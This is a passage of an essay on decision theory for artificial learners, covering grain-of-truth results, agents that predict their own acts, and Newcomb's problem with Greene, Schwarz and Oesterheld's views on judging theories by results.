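Leike and colleagues built a model class from all the environments that programs with access to such an oracle can generate. To choose between two acts, an agent with this class writes a program that outputs 1 with probability one half plus half the difference between the first act's value and the second's. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The oracle answers yes if the first act is better, no if the second is better, and at random if they are equally good. The agent's best policy is therefore a program with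 access to the oracle, so other agents with the same class already include it among their hypotheses.

No program can compute such an oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate it with answers that eventually stop changing, though the program cannot detect when they have. Their proof covers questions about programs with two possible outputs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Leike, Taylor, Cole Wyeth and Hutter, extends the result to more outputs.

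### Why good predictions do not ensure cooperation

Because the grain of truth problem is solved for this class, an older theorem applies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian agents with a grain of truth who know what game they are playing eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium when the game is repeated. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than some small amount ε by changing policy while the others keep theirs.

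The theorem requires each agent to know the game and that the others are Bayesian. Without this knowledge, a Bayesian agent may choose badly forever. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, in which one agent wins if both show the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. The first agent, which wants a match, repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The second agent wins only a third of the time, although it could win every round by doing the opposite of the pattern. But its prior makes it almost certain that any departure from its routine would lead to zero reward forever, so it never departs from it. A similar prior keeps the first agent to its pattern.

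The same device can lock agents into one action in the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that fear disaster if they ever cooperate will defect forever and earn a quarter of a point each, while two that fear disaster if they ever defect will cooperate forever and earn three quarters each. Both kinds of agent can correctly predict what they see while being wrong about the action they never try.

More exploration avoids these traps. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even in an unknown game. For any ε > 0, the probability that an agent's policy is within ε of its best reply tends to 1.

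That theorem still does not predict cooperation, because permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated dilemma however patient the players are. With the payoffs above, permanent cooperation is also an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 1/3 and both players would respond to a defection by defecting forever. Agents also need not learn how others would respond in situations that never arise, so two players who have settled on defection may never discover whether the other would cooperate again.

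*Attacking the Grain of Truth Problem* expresses hope that the result can be extended to stronger equilibria and to exploration methods that lose less reward than Thompson sampling, which loses a great deal before it converges. But stronger equilibria of this kind wouldn't produce cooperation between copies that play only once. In Leike and colleagues' framework, each player chooses by its own policy and random draws, so changing one player's act doesn't change the other's. Defecting is therefore the best reply whatever the other player does.

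### Agents that predict their own acts

Meulemans and colleagues change the hypotheses so that each one is a "universe" that generates both the agent's acts and its observations. The agent applies Bayes' rule to its own acts as well as to its observations. To compare two acts, it imagines having taken each one, updates the weights of the universes, and uses the new weights to predict what comes next. Its act therefore becomes evidence about another player that may have been built like it.

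Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two universes. In one, both players have a cooperative nature and each cooperates with probability 0.9. In the other, both have a selfish nature and each cooperates with probability 0.1. Within either universe, the players' choices are independent.

If the agent imagines cooperating, the weight of the cooperative universe rises to 0.9. The chance that the other player cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent imagines defecting, that chance is 0.18. With the payoffs in the first table, cooperating is worth 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 points and defecting is worth 3 × 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.36. The agent cooperates, although its choice has no effect on the other player in either universe.

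Meulemans and colleagues call beliefs "coupled" when knowing the agent's policy would tell it something about its environment. They measure the coupling in a particular universe by

S = log (weight of the universe / (weight of its policy × weight of its environment)).

In the example, this is log₂ (0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit. If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves like one that treats its acts as inputs from outside. The agents get their coupled beliefs from Occam's razor. A universe that contains two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the first agent's description can be reused for the second. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior that favours short descriptions in this way always produces some coupling. How much coupling a given agent gets, and whether it is enough for cooperation, depends on the details.

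Such agents can reach two kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with the other player's. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response given the true similarities between the agents. In repeated games, agents whose beliefs have a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, but they reach an approximate embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.

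Convergence therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain. In a single round between copies, an agent will cooperate only if it believes that the other will match its choice with a probability above 0.75. Two agents that consider their choices unrelated will defect, and that is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. In a repeated game, ordinary Bayesian agents can already sustain cooperation through the threat of retaliation, so the evidential link between the agents' choices matters most where that threat is missing.

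Learning can also weaken the link. Suppose the agent in the example cooperates in the first round and so does the other player. The odds of the cooperative universe rise to 81 to 1. In the second round, the agent calculates that if it defects, there is still an 82 per cent chance that the other player cooperates, because one defection is weak evidence against such a favourable record. If the agent looks only at the present round, it now values defecting at 2.64 points and cooperating at about 1.80, so it defects.

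This happens because, in both universes, the players share a nature but draw their acts separately. Once the agent knows that nature, its next act says little about the other player's. If the agent instead believed that both players run the same program with the same random numbers, their acts would match however much it learned, and it would go on cooperating. (The example also lacks a grain of truth, because neither universe contains an agent that calculates as this one does.)

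Meulemans and colleagues construct a class of universes that does contain such agents, using either a reflective oracle or a new predictor that can reason about programs that use it. Their convergence theorem covers only what happens after the acts the agent takes, so the agent could still be wrong about what an act it no longer takes would reveal.

### When the joint model fails to learn

The most direct way to make AIXI predict itself is to have it treat its actions and observations as one sequence and look for programs that generate the whole sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It plans ahead, but like the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, it counts each action as evidence about the world it is in.

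Joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth because no program in its class can compute joint AIXI's choices. Wyeth and Hutter study how this affects learning in a world where each act is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the act. They show that for some sequences of acts, the joint model never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will equal the act, however long the pattern has held. Ordinary AIXI's model learns this rule for any sequence of acts.

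The same pattern arises when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself, since the copy always makes the same move. Predicting its own acts can therefore make it harder for the agent to learn that the moves match, which is the regularity that would justify cooperating.

The failure may never occur in practice. The proof requires an adversary to choose the acts, and no program could generate the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such acts itself. The model's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the model learn any deterministic environment in its class, including this one. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question.

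Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, proposes repairing the approach with a reflective oracle, which puts the agent's own policy back into its model class. His agent considers only its next action and predicts what it will do after that, so it can allow for interference with its later choices, such as radiation damaging a robot's memory.

The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself. In an example Wyeth discusses, an agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but it fears that once in the water it would let itself sink. It never jumps in, so it never learns that it would have swum. An agent that plans its whole route does not have this problem, because it assumes it will carry out the plan.

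Wyeth stated a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but he has since marked it as "currently broken". He had overlooked that the agent may underestimate the value of acts it doesn't take. He expects evidential learning to affect how the agent plays against copies of itself, but he had not yet studied such games. He thinks this would probably require a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle.

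### Whether self-prediction amounts to EDT

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own acts without following EDT. It learns a model of its own policy so that it can plan only one step ahead and use the model to predict what it will do after that. But it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it does not treat its own acts as evidence about the other player.

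An agent with coupled beliefs can still use either causal or evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues note that a causal agent could hold the same beliefs about universes but not update them on an act it is only considering. They chose the evidential rule because it allows new ways to cooperate and because it suits current AI models, which predict acts and observations together and do not easily represent causal interventions.

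The table below applies each design to the first round of the example above. For AIXI and Self-AIXI, it splits the starting beliefs into beliefs about the agent and beliefs about the other player.

| Agent | Predicts its own acts | Chance that the other cooperates if it cooperates | Chance that the other cooperates if it defects | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | 50% | 50% | Defect |
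| Self-AIXI | Yes | 50% | 50% | Defect |
| Coupled beliefs, causal rule | Yes | 50% | 50% | Defect |
| Coupled beliefs, evidential rule | Yes | 82% | 18% | Cooperate |

Only the last agent cooperates, and it does so because its designers gave it EDT's rule as well as a model of itself. Its success is therefore evidence for EDT in games between similar agents, but it does not show that learning can replace a decision theory.

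Conversely, an agent can act as EDT advises without predicting itself. Meulemans and colleagues concede that an ordinary agent with a single hypothesis about its environment can behave as theirs does. In the example, the hypothesis would be that the other player has an 82 per cent chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates and an 18 per cent chance if it defects. They object that using a single hypothesis hides the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, which matters if the agent uses that uncertainty to explore.

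In the repeated game between exact copies, an ordinary learner could learn a hypothesis of this kind from experience, as the successful learners in Newcomb's problem did. The self-predicting agent has a clear advantage when the ordinary learner has not had time to do so, especially in a first meeting. Wyeth likewise finds that, with a reflective oracle, joint and separate beliefs differ only in their initial bias, and that each kind of agent can learn what the other assumes.

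### What to demand of similar learners

Kosoy's standard is that a learner, as it becomes more patient, should do about as well as the best policy for the world it is in. In 2019 she was unsure how to treat cooperation between agents that reason alike. Her standard is hard to apply to games between copies because the world a learner is in then depends on the learner's own program. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a universe containing a Bayesian agent depends on that agent's prior and on how it plans. If another player runs the same program, changing the program changes both players.

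"The best policy for this world" is then ambiguous. An agent that always cooperates could earn 1 point more per round by defecting if the copy's behavior stays fixed. But if the copy changes along with the agent, a pair that always defects could each earn 1 point more per round by cooperating.

Demski's argument about predictors favours the second comparison. He wanted a definition of regret that counts what an agent loses by being the sort that finds an empty box. By the same reasoning, two copies that defect lose by being the sort that defects, even if each makes the best reply to the other. This is a reason to demand cooperation from exact copies, because the same program determines both choices. The argument gives less guidance for agents that are only partly alike, because whether to demand cooperation then depends on how much the other player's behaviour would change with the agent's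 own.

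## What success over many rounds shows about a single choice

Suppose an agent has learned to take one box over a thousand rounds against a predictor that foresees each choice with 90 per cent accuracy. The agent then finds out that the next round is the last. This round meets Neal's condition that only the money from a single episode should matter, because there are no later rounds for the agent's choice to affect.

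A value-based learner has no reason to change its choice. Its averages are still about $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, and with this predictor none of that difference came from later rounds. Whether a round is the last matters only if the predictor relies on the agent's past choices. A learner that has played many ten-round games and keeps separate averages for the tenth round will learn to take both boxes in that round if the predictor looks up its previous choice, and one box if the predictor foresees its present choice.

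A causal decision theorist therefore can't treat the last round as a special case when the predictor predicts each choice. If the agent should take both boxes now, it should have done so in all thousand earlier rounds, because taking one box never caused the million to be in it. On this view, the agent gave up $1,000 a round, or $1 million in all. It has about $900 million, whereas an agent that always took both boxes would have about $101 million.

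### A habit or a false belief

The causal theorist can explain the trained agent's wealth, but the explanation depends on how the agent learned. For a value-based learner, the explanation is that the agent has only a profitable habit, which the predictor rewards much as an eccentric millionaire might pay people for being left-handed.

A Bayesian learner believes that taking one box makes the money appear, so the causal theorist can call its choice rational and its belief mistaken. Such agents are following CDT, so their wealth is poor evidence against it.

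The false belief is hard to correct just by playing the game. An event that refuted it would have to change the agent's act after the prediction was made, in a way the predictor hadn't foreseen. If a stranger bumped the agent's arm so that it picked up both boxes by mistake, it would probably find $1,001,000. If the predictor also foresees such accidents, the belief never leads to a wrong forecast. The agent needs evidence from outside the game, such as experience with ordinary boxes, whose contents don't depend on who picks them up later. A person has plenty of that evidence, but a learner that has only ever played this game has none.

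### Watching without playing

Kosoy asked how an agent could come to know what the predictor does, if not by learning. The causal theorist can reply that an agent would learn the predictor's accuracy just as well by watching hundreds of strangers play.

Neal describes a predictor for which watching the game and playing it lead to different conclusions. The predictor needs no unusual powers. It sorts people into categories by facts such as education or brain volume, finds out how often people in each category take one box, and bases its forecasts on those frequencies. It sometimes has to forecast at random to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

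In one of his examples, 80 per cent of people are in a category where only 5 per cent take one box. The rest are in a category where 55 per cent do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one, which makes it right about 77 per cent of one-boxers and 77 per cent of two-boxers. The average winnings are then:

| Category | Take one box | Take both boxes |
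|---|---|---|
| Larger (80% of people) | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller (20% of people) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Someone who doesn't know the categories sees only the last row, and concludes that one-boxers win more than three times as much. But suppose one of these people could play repeatedly, with the predictor making a new forecast each round based only on her category. The opaque box would be full equally often whatever she chose, so she would average $1,000 more by taking both boxes. In the smaller category, she would see this after trying each choice once. In the larger one, she would need to try each choice nearly a million times, because the opaque box is full only occasionally and so individual payoffs vary widely.

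With this predictor, a patient learner ends up agreeing with the causal theorist. If the predictor instead foresees the act itself, a player who chooses by coin toss finds that the opaque box contains money only when the coin tells her to take just that box. Watching others play and playing herself then both favour taking one box. Kosoy was right that practice matters, since a player can vary her own acts and see whether the forecasts change with them, which a spectator can't do.

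A spectator must also decide whether it resembles the people it has watched. The trained agent in its last round may instead know its category too well, like the graduate student in the game-show story. If it learns that the predictor has classed it among agents that nearly always take one box, taking both is the better choice even under EDT.

People seem willing to rely on a track record they have only been told about. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and that 92 per cent of those who took one box had found the prize, against 17 per cent of those who took both. No such program existed, but 65 per cent of the participants took one box. Neal doesn't count this as a proper Newcomb problem, because the stakes were only about a dollar and people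 probably didn't think for long.

### Choosing without knowing the category

A person who plays Neal's game only once may not know how the predictor treats her category. If she doesn't, her choice is evidence about that treatment, and EDT tells her to take one box. Neal answers that if she knew all the causes linking her choice with the forecast, she would take both boxes, whatever those causes were. He concludes that she should take both even without knowing them.

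The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument with a story in which the predictor bases its prediction on a gene. A participant can pay $500 to learn which variant she has, and therefore what is in the box. She would take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock concludes that she should take both now and save the $500. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that the test would change her problem, because her choice is no longer evidence of what the box contains once she already knows. It can therefore be rational to take one box if she hasn't had the test and both if she has.

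Neal finds Ahmed's position plainly irrational in the parallel case of a smoker who could pay to learn whether she has the lesion. Payoffs can't settle this disagreement. One-boxers are richer on average among people who haven't taken the test, but two-boxers are richer by $1,000 among people with the same variant. Neal and Ahmed can accept both facts and still disagree about which should guide someone who doesn't know her variant.

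### When the predictor runs a copy

Neal doubts that sorting people into categories could make a predictor right 99.99 per cent of the time. He argues that the predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail. He assumes that a mind depends on how a system functions, not on what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious too. A participant deliberating in front of the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation.

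If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. She gives each possibility a probability of one half, so by CDT's reckoning one-boxing is better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT and EDT therefore both recommend taking one box. This holds in a single game and in a last round, because the simulated participant thinks she is in the last round too.

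The calculation assumes that she would care about the real participant's winnings even if she were the simulation. If she didn't, only the possibility that she is real would count, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre because the two are so alike. He notes that an AI program would be far easier to copy exactly than a person, but he treats an AI's choice as a separate problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

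Reasoning about a single choice can succeed where learning from repeated rounds fails. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations of the participant, each with its own random numbers, and goes by the majority. If the participant and her simulations all take one box with probability p, her expected winnings are highest at p = 0.99983, where they are eight cents more than if she always took one box. Neal shows that a causal reasoner who doesn't know whether she is the participant or one of the simulations arrives at the same p. But a value-based learner remembers only the real rounds, so it drifts towards two-boxing and loses nearly the whole million. The same drift occurs with other predictors that can't foresee the learner's random draws.

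### Learning while deliberating

An agent that plays only once can still learn before it chooses, by noticing what it is inclined to do. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, distinguishes this from learning by observation because deliberation has no outside input. As the agent becomes surer that it will take only the opaque box, it also becomes surer that this box is full. This changes the values of the two acts, which may change what the agent expects to do.

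The tickle defence relied on a feeling that reveals the hidden cause. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a sophisticated agent can always use its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires instead. Eells reasoned that a hidden cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows them, its act gives no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

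The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a difficulty with this. In his model, the agent gradually shifts probability towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value. Let t be the probability it gives to taking both boxes, and let g be how much likelier the box is to be full if the agent takes one box than if it takes both. Then

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = g × 1,000,000 − 1,000,

so one-boxing is ahead as long as g is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that g shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

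For example, suppose g = 3.2 × t × (1 − t), which is 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided. As this agent moves towards one-boxing, g falls. At t = 0.0003, g has fallen to 0.001 and the two acts are equally good, so the agent stops there. Self-knowledge has by then removed nearly all the evidential link, but the agent is already almost certain to take one box. It ends up taking both only if it begins more than 99.97 per cent sure that it will.

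Huttegger drops one of the assumptions Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and argues that in plausible models of deliberation an evidential agent comes to agree with CDT. He calls the proposal modest because the two theories can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its decisions.

An agent that has played many rounds can check whether g really shrinks. After settling its beliefs and desires, it can occasionally let a coin decide its choice. If the predictor knows only the agent's attitudes, the box's contents won't correlate with the coin flips, as Eells and Jeffrey's argument implies. If the predictor foresees the act itself, the contents will correlate with the flips, however well the agent knows itself. The trained agent therefore enters its last round with evidence it would lack if it had only deliberated.

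An agent that knows what it will choose can also still choose badly. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two closed boxes it expects the agent not to take, and the agent follows a fixed rule that the predictor knows. If the agent knows that its rule selects the left box, it should believe that the money is in the box on the right. If the rule told it to switch to the right box because of this belief, the predictor would foresee that too and put the money in the left box. With any fixed rule, the agent correctly expects to choose the empty box. It could earn an average of $500 only by tossing a coin whose result the predictor couldn't foresee.

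In Newcomb's problem, how much the agent can learn about the opaque box from its own choice depends on what the predictor knows that the agent doesn't. If the predictor knows only what the agent knows, the agent can work out the forecast before choosing, and should take both boxes. If the agent believes that the predictor's extra information almost determines the agent's choice, choosing one box remains strong evidence that the opaque box contains the million.

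### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers usually reply that every one-boxer could have done better by taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend on the far side of the boxes who can see into the opaque one. Whether it is full or empty, the friend would want the agent to take both.

Neal devised an "impersonal" version of the problem to show that the question about riches can mislead. The predictor makes the same forecast for a whole population, according to what most of its members would do. A participant knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80 or 20 per cent, thinks these equally likely, and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, Bayes' rule gives the probability that most people would do the same:

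(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Under EDT, she should therefore take one box, as she should against an ordinary predictor that was right 80 per cent of the time. But everyone in the population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

This is a good reply to someone who compares neighbours. It is less convincing if there are many such populations, half with a one-boxing majority and half with a two-boxing majority. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the box is full. A one-boxer could still ask why two-boxers as a group are poorer, and they would have to answer that most of them live where the box is empty.

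### Judging theories by their results

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) proposes judging decision theories by experiment, as a pharmaceutical scientist would test how well a drug treats a disease. The experiments are thought experiments, in which the description of the problem determines the results. He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people to name heads or tails, with a prize for both if they matched. Picking at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better, although no axiom of rational choice favours heads. Schelling thought that a rule that works best in such a game is a rational one.

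The results of an experiment depend on what the experimenter varies and what she holds fixed. If she varies the act and holds the forecast fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If she varies the act and lets the forecast vary with it, one-boxers earn more, the result EDT relies on. Greene suggests varying the agent's decision theory instead. Having a theory that recommends one box causes the agent to get the million, because an accurate predictor responds to the theory. He concludes that the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary, and that someone who cares only about causes can still endorse one-boxing.

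A learner that averages the payoffs from each act does not hold the prediction fixed when it compares acts, so its results favour evidential decision theory (EDT). Learning over whole plans and selection in a population come closer to Greene's own experiment, because both compare dispositions by all the consequences of having them.

Greene doesn't think EDT wins the contest, because its success doesn't generalise. Evidential decision theorists get rich when the box is opaque, but if both boxes are transparent, they take both and usually end up poor, like causal decision theorists. Greene wants a theory that makes agents rich in both problems and continues to do better elsewhere. The same objection applies to a trained agent, because a thousand profitable rounds with an opaque box don't show that the agent would do well if it could see inside.

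Applying the test to choices made under uncertainty raises another difficulty, because most decision theorists hold that a rational choice depends on what the agent believes, while results depend on what is true. Greene therefore constructs a situation for each problem in which the agent's inaccurate beliefs can do no harm, and asks what the average result would be. This keeps a theory from getting credit for a lucky guess, but it also excludes most of what a real learner goes through before its beliefs become accurate.

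### Which results count

Wolfgang Schwarz criticises this way of judging in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better than others, but Schwarz points out that this depends on the environment. If someone offered terrible options to anyone who follows functional decision theory and excellent ones to followers of CDT, nobody would take the results as evidence about which theory is rational.

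He also describes a case in which nobody is trying to punish followers of the theory. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably never have existed, and he values existing, even miserably. The theory therefore recommends having children, and by following it he has a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would in his place.

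The result also depends on how one measures success. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin a man unless he pays $1. Among people in this position, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if one also counts how rarely anyone tries to blackmail them. Schwarz agrees that an engineer should count this when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he denies that it bears on what the man should do once the demand has arrived, since the man can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

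One way to answer the engineer's question is to train an agent over many rounds. Schwarz's distinction is most convincing when the agent already knows its situation, as the blackmailed man does. It is less convincing when the box is opaque, because the people "in this position" include some with full boxes and some with empty ones, and the one-boxers among them do better. Two-boxers do better only if we compare people whose boxes hold the same amount, and a one-boxer has no reason to accept that as the right comparison.

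Schwarz adds that an engineer can change what the agent cares about and keep its decision theory the same. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A causal decision theorist who cares only about herself confesses. If she cares equally about her clone, she counts their years together. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so CDT can recommend it. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist that cares about others.

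### Who computes the reward

In most training, the agent doesn't judge its own success. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks whether an agent that maximises an overseer's scores ends up following its own decision theory or the one the overseer uses to compute the scores.

The agent's choice depends on what the overseer sees. If she sees how much money the agent has won, her theory makes no difference, because the score depends only on the money, and the agent chooses according to its own theory. If she sees only which act the agent took, she has to estimate the winnings from the act. The agent then does best to choose the act her formula rates highest, even if its own theory favours the other.

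| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Choice with an evidential overseer | Choice with a causal overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | EDT | One box | One box |
| The money | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Only the act | EDT | One box | Both boxes |
| Only the act | CDT | One box | Both boxes |

Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. An evidential overseer who sees only the act scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. A causal overseer who thinks the box equally likely to be full or empty scores one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000.

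Once the agent has taken both boxes, the causal overseer agrees that it has probably won only $1,000, so the evidential figure is the more accurate estimate of its winnings. But if she uses that figure as the reward, she encourages the agent to take one box, which she considers irrational. To avoid encouraging that choice, she would have to give a score that she thinks is inaccurate.

Oesterheld leaves out the learning process and assumes the agent already has a model of the world. But the same scores would similarly affect a value-based learner. Two copies of the same program could therefore both train successfully, one on the money and the other on the causal overseer's scores, and then make opposite choices in a final round against the same predictor.

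If an engineer wants the overseer's decision theory to guide the agent's choices, the overseer must assign the score before seeing the outcome. Oesterheld notes that this makes the score less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer bases the score on both the act and the outcome, the engineer needs to make sure that the overseer and the agent follow the same decision theory.
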